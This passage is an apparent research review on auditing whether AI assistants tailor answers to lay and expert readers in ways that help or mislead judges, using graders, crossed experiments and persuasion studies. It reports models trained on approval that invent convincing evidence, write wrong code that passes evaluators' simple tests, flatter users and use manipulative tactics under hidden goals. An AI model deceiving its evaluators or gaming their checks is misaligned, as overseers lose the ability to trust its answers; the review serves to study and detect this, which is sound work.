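Length and reading level are the easiest properties to measure, but they don't capture what an answer claims. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, a common reading-level formula, depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses it to look for signs that a model takes the user for an expert, and notes that a change in grade may reflect style, content or both. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), when the stated audience moved up from college level, GPT-5 mini wrote longer answers 92% of the time but increased the measured amount of information only 59% of the time.

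Methods that do look for claims make different errors:

| Method | Main strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Cheap and repeatable | Misses paraphrases and counts a warning as a recommendation |
| Entailment models | Separate contradiction from silence | Flag small details along with important losses |
| Model graders | Recognise paraphrases at scale | Apply different strictness to different kinds of claim |
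| Human experts | Notice omissions that nobody listed | Work slowly and disagree with one another |

Word matching, which the smoking audit used, would easily find "kidney" in the ibuprofen answers but would detect "people often tolerate short use" less reliably, because writers can phrase that claim in many ways.

An entailment model classifies whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and these three classes fit the three marks. Trienes and colleagues built such a system to compare individual facts in the original and simplified abstracts. It identified lost information better than the open models they prompted directly, but it split the losses into smaller pieces than people did. They concluded that none of their automatic methods identified information loss reliably by human standards. Those systems are nearly three years old, and current models may do better.

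Model graders are now the usual choice. Pradeep and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a marker on lists that a model had drafted and human assessors had edited. It was stricter than the assessors, giving full credit in 27% of cases compared with their 36%, and it used the "partial" mark almost three times as often. They also measured how closely human and automatic scoring agreed on the ranking of competing systems, using a correlation on which 1 means identical order. When models wrote the lists and did the marking, the correlation was 0.89 for overall rankings but averaged only 0.49 on single questions. The single-question average rose to 0.66 when people edited the lists and a model did only the marking. Pharmacists should therefore keep control of the list even if a model does the marking, and nobody should rely on an automatic score for a single answer.

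Human marks are not a perfect standard either. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared a model grader, Gemma-4-31B, with physicians who had marked thousands of health answers against fixed criteria. On an agreement score with a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.698 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reported a similar score, 0.707, for GPT-4.1 on a sample from the same collection. Expert work is also slow. Pradeep and colleagues' assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list from scratch and about an hour to edit a drafted one.

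Experts are still best at noticing what a list has missed. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed answers about research papers, and all ten pointed out some kind of incompleteness before being prompted to look for it. Some omissions left answers that looked plausible but were unusable in practice.

For an audience comparison, a grader's overall strictness matters less than whether it is equally strict with both sets of answers. Suppose that 80% of the answers for each audience contain a claim, and that the grader recognises it 95% of the time in technical language but only 80% of the time in plain language. The measured rates will be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 percentage points even though the true rates are equal. Subtracting the noise floor won't remove this error, because it is systematic and would remain however many answers were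 graded. *MeditronFO* reports a similar problem between types of criteria. Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a specific case and stricter on general ones, so no single correction could align the two graders.

An evaluator can check for this directly by having a pharmacist take 50 answers written for experts and rewrite them in plain language, keeping every claim at the same strength. The true gap between the two sets is then zero, so any gap in the grader's scores is grader error. People should also mark a sample of the real answers to each audience, and the evaluator should report the grader's error rate separately for each audience.

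### What a perfect score can miss

An assistant that told every reader ibuprofen was harmless would be perfectly invariant. Both gaps would be zero, and its verdict and confidence would match across readers. Only the coverage and contradiction rates would reveal the error, because they compare the answers with the pharmacists' list. If the pharmacists had left a risk off that list, those rates would not detect its omission from the answers.

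A fixed list also omits anything the assistant adds for a particular reader. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), models wrote plain summaries of medical reviews with and without a profile of the reader. With the profile, GPT-5.2's score for staying faithful to the source slipped only from 0.98 to 0.95, but its score for explanations it had added, which the researchers checked against passages from the medical literature, fell from 0.64 to 0.51. An explanation that failed this check isn't necessarily false, since the system may not have retrieved the passage containing the relevant evidence. Still, an auditor who marked only claims from the source would have missed most of the change. Markers should record claims that appear for one audience and aren't on the list, and pharmacists should check them.

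Giving everyone the same text would guarantee a perfect consistency score, but the text might suit neither reader. Chan and colleagues also had 50 lay people read medical summaries and answer questions about them. Participants averaged 9.8 points after reading summaries a model had tailored to their own questions, and 9.0 after reading fixed summaries written by experts. However, they always read the fixed summaries first and chatted with the model before reading the personalised ones, so the tailoring may not explain the whole difference.

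The same sentence can also convey different claims to different readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people how widely research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For unqualified statements such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", psychologists gave ratings about 0.3 points lower than laypeople, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points lower. A pharmacist who reads "ibuprofen harms the kidneys of people on lisinopril" may assume it means only some of them, while the office manager may not. To leave both readers with the same belief, the assistant might have to write "some people" for the office manager.

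In the same study, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the unqualified statements as applying even more widely than laypeople did, by about 0.3 and 0.5 points. A model grader that reads sentences this broadly may misjudge what either human audience will take from them.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes keeping one shared body of evidence and giving each audience its own view of it. A simplification has to preserve the relationships its reader will rely on. For the office manager, these include the link between the water tablet and the kidneys.

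Coverage also doesn't measure emphasis or order, which can mislead even when every claim is present at full strength. Markers can record where each claim appears and how much space it gets, then compare those figures across audiences as they do inclusion rates. But establishing which answer leads to a better decision requires an experiment with people or models acting as judges.

### Asking the model whether its answer would change

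Evaluators might not need this marking if they could ask the assistant, "Would you have answered differently if I were a pharmacist?" In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer such questions. To find out whether an edit to a prompt mattered, they sampled new responses and measured how often the original behaviour still occurred. They then showed the model its original conversation and asked it to predict the edit's effect.

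One test used Reddit disputes in which the user had stated an opinion about who was at fault. The researchers asked each model whether its answer would change without that opinion, and in half the cases it would have. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, practically always answered yes, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B practically always answered no. An auditor relying on these replies would wrongly conclude that the user's opinion affected practically all of the small model's answers and practically none of the large model's.

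Training on the results of tens of thousands of such experiments helped, though unevenly. The small model then identified 82% of the disputes in which the opinion had mattered and raised false alarms in 9% of the others. The large model identified only 11% but raised no false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model knows something about itself that an outsider can't see. They trained two small models on the same data about one of them, then repeated this with data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. A self-report of this kind is therefore probably no better evidence than the opinion of another model that has read the same conversation and had the same training.

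These tests concerned opinions, planted hints and other features of prompts, not the reader's expertise. They were also easier than an audit would be, because the researchers left out edits that changed a behaviour by 15 to 50 percentage points. In the invented ibuprofen example, the pharmacist hears about a safer alternative 40 points less often than the office manager, a difference within the excluded range.

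An evaluator can check directly by asking the question again as the other reader. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample a model's responses can run the experiment instead of asking for a prediction. Explanations can still suggest which experiment to run. In one of their investigations, a model misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the names "max" and "min" suggested a range. After the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. If an assistant explains that it left out the diuretic warning because the office manager sounded unworried, the evaluator can rewrite the prompt so that the manager sounds worried, collect another 20 answers and see whether the warning comes back.

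## Testing whether tailoring helps or misleads judges

An office manager may decide correctly about the ibuprofen without hearing about diuretics, or may be misled by an answer's tone even after hearing every claim on the pharmacists' list. To find out whether the answers help or mislead, the evaluator has to give them to people and record which ones they accept.

### Crossing the text, the answer and the judge

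A suitable experiment varies the intended reader of the text, whether its answer is correct, and who judges it. For the 75-year-old mother on lisinopril and a water tablet, the assistant writes four texts. Two argue correctly that she should not take ibuprofen without asking her doctor, one for an office manager and one for a pharmacist. The other two argue wrongly, for the same two readers, that she can take it for a week without precautions. Office managers and pharmacists judge all four kinds of text, which gives eight combinations. The assistant also writes a correct and a wrong text without knowing anything about the reader, to show how the judges do without tailoring.

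No judge should see the same question twice, because reading the first text would help them judge the second. The experiment therefore needs many questions. Judges should not know which reader a text was written for, and the evaluator should tell every judge the same thing about how often the answers are right.

The evaluator can get wrong answers by instructing the assistant to argue for them or by collecting mistakes the assistant makes unprompted. The first method produces as many wrong answers as the experiment needs, but the assistant might never write such texts without the instruction. Unprompted mistakes are more realistic, but a good assistant makes few of them. They probably also cluster on hard questions, so the evaluator should compare them with correct answers to questions that are about as hard.

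The pattern across the eight combinations helps show whether tailoring helps or misleads the judges. If office managers tell right answers from wrong ones better with the lay texts, and pharmacists do so better with the expert texts, tailoring helps both groups. If office managers accept a wrong answer more often in its lay version, but pharmacists reject that version, the text probably exploits something office managers can't check. If pharmacists accept it too, the lay version may have left out the detail that would have exposed the error. An experiment in which each group read only its own version couldn't distinguish these cases.

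### Why approval is not enough

The table gives invented figures for lay judges who read three versions of the answers. In each row, discrimination is the first rate minus the second. The last two columns assume that half the answers are correct.

| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Overall approval | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untailored | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 55% | 65% |
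| Helpful tailoring | 80% | 45% | 0.35 | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Harmful tailoring | 75% | 60% | 0.15 | 67.5% | 57.5% |

Both kinds of tailoring persuade more, since judges accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. Approval is highest for the harmful version, so a developer who trained on it would favour that version. Discrimination rises with the helpful tailoring and halves with the harmful tailoring. On an even mix, the judges' accuracy follows directly from it:

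Accuracy = ½ × (correct accepted) + ½ × (1 − wrong accepted) = ½ + ½ × discrimination

Accuracy can be misleading when the mix of right and wrong answers is uneven. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, as a good one might be on common drugs. Judges would then be right about 69% of the untailored answers, 77.5% of the helpfully tailored ones and 71.5% of the harmfully tailored ones. Harmful tailoring appears to help because it makes judges accept more answers, right or wrong, and most answers are right. A judge who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, with a discrimination of zero. The evaluator should therefore report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, whatever the mix.

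A modest benefit takes far more judgements to detect than a serious harm. The test compares four groups of judgements, covering correct and wrong answers in both untailored and tailored versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harmful tailoring in the table, the evaluator would need about 300 judgements per group, or about 1,200 in total. The same chance of detecting the helpful tailoring would require about 2,700 per group, or nearly 11,000 in total. These estimates assume independent judgements, so an experiment in which each judge reads dozens of texts would need more.

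### What training on approval did to evaluators

Much of the concern about approval comes from an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer, and to write Python programs. For the reading task, they tried one reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because student evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

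People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. The rates at which evaluators accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

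| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Judges' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted 50% to 62% more wrong answers. The models' accuracy barely improved. With the general reward, about half the reading answers were correct both before and after training, so the error rates imply that evaluators' discrimination between correct and wrong answers fell from about 0.18 to 0.04.

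The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the evaluators' tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer.

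Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the study's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Training could therefore make the model more persuasive but had almost no way to make it more accurate.

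Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. However, they reran only the reading task with the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluations. Truncation also affected roughly a third of the programming problems, though Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

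*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They defend the design by saying that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people can't check a long article in the time they have. The second point is partly convincing, since a lay rater asked about ibuprofen may be in much the same position as a reward model that can't see the passage. But the reply doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that had to answer. A commercial assistant usually has access to the relevant facts and can earn approval by getting them right.

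The human results still show that people under time pressure accepted more wrong answers when the texts came from a model trained in this way. But the critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary training produces such texts to the same degree. The experiment also can't compare lay and expert judges because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, they did not vary the evaluators' ability. The models did not adapt to individual readers either, so any tailoring was to the habits of hurried evaluators in general.

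Some separate evidence suggests that approval and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after training on human feedback, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The language measures count features of the text, so they don't show how many wrong answers people accepted.

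### What lay judges miss

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared lay and expert ratings of the same medical answers. The researchers took 30 posts from a forum where people ask doctors questions and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answer every post. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated all 90 answers on five-point scales, without knowing which model wrote which.

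| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) | Actionability (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 | 4.36 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 | 3.87 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 | 3.65 |

Physicians saw clear differences in accuracy between the three models, but laypeople trusted them about equally. Afolabi and colleagues say the lay ratings differed little between models, but this is true only of trust. Laypeople rated the most accurate model the hardest to understand but the best at giving clear steps to follow. The usefulness of a lay rating therefore depends partly on what the evaluator asks about. A developer who chose a model by ease of understanding would pick the least accurate of the three, while one who chose by clarity of steps would pick the most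 accurate.

The study can't show how well laypeople detect errors, because the researchers didn't ask them whether an answer was correct. The groups rated different qualities, so their scores can't be subtracted from each other. The sample was small, and the laypeople averaged about 25 years old. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have made them less complete.

In *What Users Cannot See*, a study of emotional support by Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), laypeople tried to spot specific behaviours. GPT-5.6 answered posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, with no special instructions, in the role of a close friend, or in the role of a therapist. Both roles made it more soothing. As a friend, it more often endorsed the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while as a therapist it more often offered another way to see the situation.

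The researchers then showed 94 US adults some of these responses, and each response got about three lay ratings. Two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the responses. Both trained raters found a form of endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters found it in 18 of those (60%). Lay raters considered the three kinds of response about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4.

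By majority vote, lay raters were about as good at detecting endorsement as they were at detecting soothing or offering another view. This suggests a different reading from Chi and colleagues' conclusion that lay people have particular difficulty with endorsement. The raters reported endorsement in 14% of the cases where the experts agreed it was absent, so their discrimination was 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46, compared with 0.86 − 0.41 = 0.45 for soothing and 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47 for offering another view. They were more willing to report soothing than endorsement. Individual lay raters did agree with one another much less about endorsement, so a single rater's opinion of it is unreliable.

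Endorsing someone's view is sometimes right, since the person may well have been treated unfairly. But the helpfulness ratings did not show that the friend and the therapist were taking different positions on the same dispute.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar mismatch for resistance to pressure. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a false or alternative answer to factual questions, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

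In a separate study, 200 people each talked to one of the four versions about policies such as a four-day working week. The objective version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and people were also less satisfied with it. They trusted it less than the version without instructions. Ratings did not differ significantly between the version without instructions and the two sycophantic ones.

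These results don't mean that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in conversations about policy, where there was often no correct answer. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked only the tone. A crossed design could separate the effects of accuracy and tone by having people judge correct and wrong factual answers in both a warm and a blunt style.

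### When extra research doesn't help

Lay judges might do better with more time and a search engine. *Confirmation bias* describes a test of this with 106 freelancers in the UK. They answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look into.

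GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Experts reviewed the suggestions for questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

The participants still had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. A score of 74% doesn't show how much they had, because it is compatible with very different levels of discrimination, meaning the gap between the shares of correct and wrong answers a person accepts. Someone who accepted 80% of GPT-4's correct answers and 44% of its wrong ones would score 74%, with a discrimination of 0.36. Someone who accepted 95% and 89% would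 get the same score with a discrimination of only 0.06.

More worryingly, their research made them, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. An office manager who searches for ibuprofen and lisinopril could make the same mistake after reading several pages on short-term pain relief that don't mention diuretics.

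The same paper casts doubt on an encouraging earlier result. Bowman and colleagues had found that laypeople working with a model did better on hard exam questions than either did alone. In the paper's reanalysis of those conversations, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Many may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. The longer conversations may not have caused the mistakes, since people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. Even so, judges who defer when unsure can't catch a model's errors on the questions where they need help. Other studies give the judge an opposing AI debater, which may point out what a search would miss.

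### When an expert is a safe reference

All these comparisons rely on someone to say which answers are correct, and experts can be wrong too. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked a clinician to judge 222 AI-written solutions to difficult medical exam questions, 160 of which contained errors. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions that a judge recognises with the share of solutions the judge calls correct that really are. The clinician scored 0.548 out of 1 and the best AI model scored 0.937. Calling every solution correct would have scored about 0.44. The clinician identified the actual error in 34% of the flawed solutions, and the best model did so in 80%.

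Several clinicians had set the correct labels, and Recchia and colleagues caution that a group might have done better than one person. On a different task, checking individual sentences about surgery, the majority view of three clinicians scored 0.940 and the best model scored 0.936.

Agreement among experts also depends on what they are judging. The two trained raters in the emotional-support study agreed closely about soothing (0.80, where 1 is perfect), but only modestly about endorsement (0.40). Lay raters were tested only on 30 cases where both trained raters agreed, so it is unknown how they compare on disputed cases. In the medical study, the reliability of the physicians' averaged ratings was 0.49, about the same as the laypeople's 0.50. Physicians saw clearer differences between models, but their scores for any single answer are an unreliable standard.

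Experts in a hurry develop habits that a system can exploit. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This was a sensible use of ten minutes, but predictable enough to imitate in a reward. A pharmacist with many answers to approve might similarly check only the dose and the main interaction.

An expert panel is a reasonable reference when its members know the particular subject, work independently, have enough time and don't see the system's verdict first. The evaluator can test the panel by slipping in questions with established answers, including some with planted errors, and calculating how well it discriminates between correct and incorrect answers. Cases on which the panel remains split belong in a separate category. The experts who set the answer key should not also serve as the expert judges in the crossed design,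 or their agreement with the key will make them look more accurate than they are.

Random mistakes in the key make all the texts look less informative. If half the answers are correct, and the key mislabels 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, measured discrimination is 80% of its true value. The three values in the invented example would shrink from 0.30, 0.35 and 0.15 to 0.24, 0.28 and 0.12, but their order would stay the same. But if the experts set the key after reading the tailored texts, the texts could mislead them too, and the order might change.

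### Which changes threaten oversight

A change to an answer threatens oversight if it makes the judges who will actually decide more likely to accept wrong answers. Those judges may be contractors with three minutes per answer during training, or patients after release. If a hospital requires a pharmacist to approve each answer, the judge is the pharmacist, working in whatever time the hospital allows. Evidence that an unhurried specialist would catch an error gives little reassurance if no such specialist will see the answer. If another AI system decides, the evaluator has to test that system, since training can exploit its weaknesses too.

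By this criterion, even the helpful tailoring in the invented example carries a risk, because it raises acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 45%. The developer may be able to remove that risk by asking judges how sure they are and requiring more confidence before counting an answer as accepted. Under a standard statistical model of such judgements, a confidence threshold strict enough to bring acceptance of wrong answers back to 40% would still accept about 76% of correct ones, compared with 70% for the untailored version. With the harmful tailoring, the same correction would accept only about 57% of correct answers. A stricter threshold can therefore correct for judges who accept answers too readily, but it can't restore their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

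The clearest example of a threat comes from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which trained models invented evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote less readable code. After the models were trained, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, but it is uncertain how often ordinary training has this effect.

A verdict that follows the reader's mistaken opinion is very likely a threat too. Someone who already believes that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril has little reason to reject an answer that agrees. The ratings in Naveed and Fain's study suggest that people may not penalise answers for following their opinions, but no one in the study judged whether particular answers were correct. A missing diuretic warning is also a likely threat when the judge is an office manager, and probably less of one when the judge is a pharmacist.

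There is no similar evidence against plain wording or a warmer tone. They are a threat only if they lead judges to accept more wrong answers, which the crossed design can test by changing the style and keeping the claims the same. Unnecessary refusals, such as those that less educated users received in earlier audits, harm people by withholding correct answers rather than by getting wrong ones approved.

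## Using persuasion studies to isolate the effect of tailoring

Persuasion researchers have run experiments close to the crossed design, some with tens of thousands of participants. These experiments usually measure how far an AI system moves people's opinions, not whether it leaves them better informed. But a few compare a system given information about its reader with the same system given none.

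### What a persuasion experiment has to compare

In a basic persuasion experiment, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, have an AI system argue for it to some of them, and then ask everyone again. The people who heard no argument are the control group. If agreement rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale among those who heard the argument and by 1 point in the control group, the argument's effect is 9 points. Some researchers measure behaviour instead, such as whether people give up money.

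A good argument might produce those 9 points without tailoring. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the researchers need another group who hear the same model argue for the same position when it has no information about them. If that group moves 8 points more than the control group, tailoring added 1 point.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) added a comparison with text tailored to the wrong person. Participants read six short appeals from cancer charities and could give away some of a 10-cent bonus. People or GPT-4.5 had written each appeal for no specific reader, for someone of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for someone quite different. If the mismatched appeals had worked as well as the matched ones, the benefit would have come from writing for a specific person, not from the fit. Matched appeals did better than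 generic ones in the second experiment (642 people) but not in the first (658 people), where mismatched appeals did worse.

The average effect of tailoring on persuasion, whether positive or zero, doesn't show whether tailoring harms judges. An average of zero could mean that tailoring made people more likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to accept correct ones, and the two changes cancelled out. Most of these experiments can't detect that, because they use political questions with no agreed answer.

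### What GPT-4 gained from personal facts

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to argue more persuasively. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

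Participants had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when they debated GPT-4 with the personal facts than when they debated a human without them. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. But this comparison replaces a person with GPT-4 as well as adding the facts. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nonetheless cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

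Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the true effect could be zero or very large. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* (2026) that the original article called this difference significant because of a calculation error. Only about 150 people debated each version. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, researchers would need about 350 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

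Human debaters did not become significantly more persuasive when they received the same facts. GPT-4's writing scored about the same on measures such as tone and analytical language whether or not it had the facts. If the facts helped GPT-4, they probably affected its choice of arguments more than its style.

### Facts persuaded more than personalization

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, could measure much smaller effects. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information: adding the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, training models on conversations that included such details, and training a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalization moved opinions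 a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalization had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. Several other changes had much larger effects, but they also made the models less accurate.

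| Change to the system | Added persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Using a reward model to pick persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 points | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 points | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |

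The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Models that make more claims may simply make more mistakes. The mistakes could still mislead lay judges, because an answer full of factual claims looks well researched to someone who can't tell which ones are wrong.

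### Why the results seem to conflict

Many studies compare AI with people, which doesn't show what tailoring adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations. Only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization, so the meta-analysis can't settle whether personalization works.

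Other studies have no untailored version. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. When Lin and colleagues ran another experiment with a group that received unpersonalized answers, they found no significant difference.

Even the "untailored" models in these conversations could adapt to what people told them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. This may be partly because the model could answer each person's objections, though the conversations also had room for more facts. The small effect of personalization is therefore the effect of adding personal details when the model can already respond to the person. Those details might add more to a single written answer, where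 the model has less information about the reader.

The untailored arguments may also be hard to improve. Caffier and colleagues list *Tailored Truths* (2025) among the studies that found no benefit from personalization. The paper cites earlier research in which people found facts and ideas the most persuasive. Models relied on facts and ideas even when they weren't instructed to use a particular strategy.

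Researchers use "personalization" to mean quite different things. Yazan and colleagues tested a kind that resembles explaining a subject to a layperson. They gave 407 people in the UK a fictional case in which experts recommended a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments for everyone, but explained them to some participants with analogies and terms from their own work, studies or hobbies.

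The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. Using the person's background while keeping a neutral tone reduced the shift away from the experts by about 7 points out of 100. A warm tone alone had a similar effect, but combining the two was about as persuasive as the plain version. Participants' decisions hardly differed between versions, with 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejecting it in each.

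This is some evidence that familiar explanations don't automatically make people easier to persuade. But the assistant announced what it was doing ("Let me explain it based on your background"), which may have made people wary. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the drop in persuasion was no longer significant after Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability. Since neither the experts nor the assistant was right, the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped anyone judge better.

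### Persuading without planning around the listener

Personal information helps a persuader only if the persuader can work out what would change that person's mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game about three policy proposals. The persuader knew nine facts about the proposals, four of which the listener didn't know. Learning two particular facts would lead the listener to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead them to choose a different one. To win, the persuader had to reveal some facts and withhold others, much as an assistant might leave out a material claim for a lay reader.

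The first listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

With human listeners, however, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, both when the listeners played an assigned role and when the researchers measured changes in their real beliefs. The advantage was significant when o3 could see the listeners' knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states, for example by using rhetoric that works on most listeners.

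That conclusion is only limited reassurance about tailoring. Newer models may be better than o3 at finding out what a listener knows, and users often volunteer this information. Someone who writes "I'm an office manager with no medical training" has already told the model the kind of thing o3 failed to find out in the game.

In ordinary conversations, models also seem to rely on fairly general techniques. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models and labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. The models were not told to persuade, but they used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of replies. The mix of techniques was much the same across 15 styles of user response, such as arguing or asking for facts, but varied by topic. For example, the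 models used far more encouragement in conversations about mental health.

The list of techniques included giving reasons and evidence, so those figures don't mean that nearly every reply was manipulative. The simulated users also differed in how they responded, not in what they knew. An assistant could appeal to logic equally often with pharmacists and office managers while giving the office managers worse reasons.

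### How often manipulative tactics appear and how often they work

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative tactics separately from their effects, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with the model, or read cards that favoured one side.

The model had a hidden goal in both versions. One prompt also included instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other included instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their opinions again and chose whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

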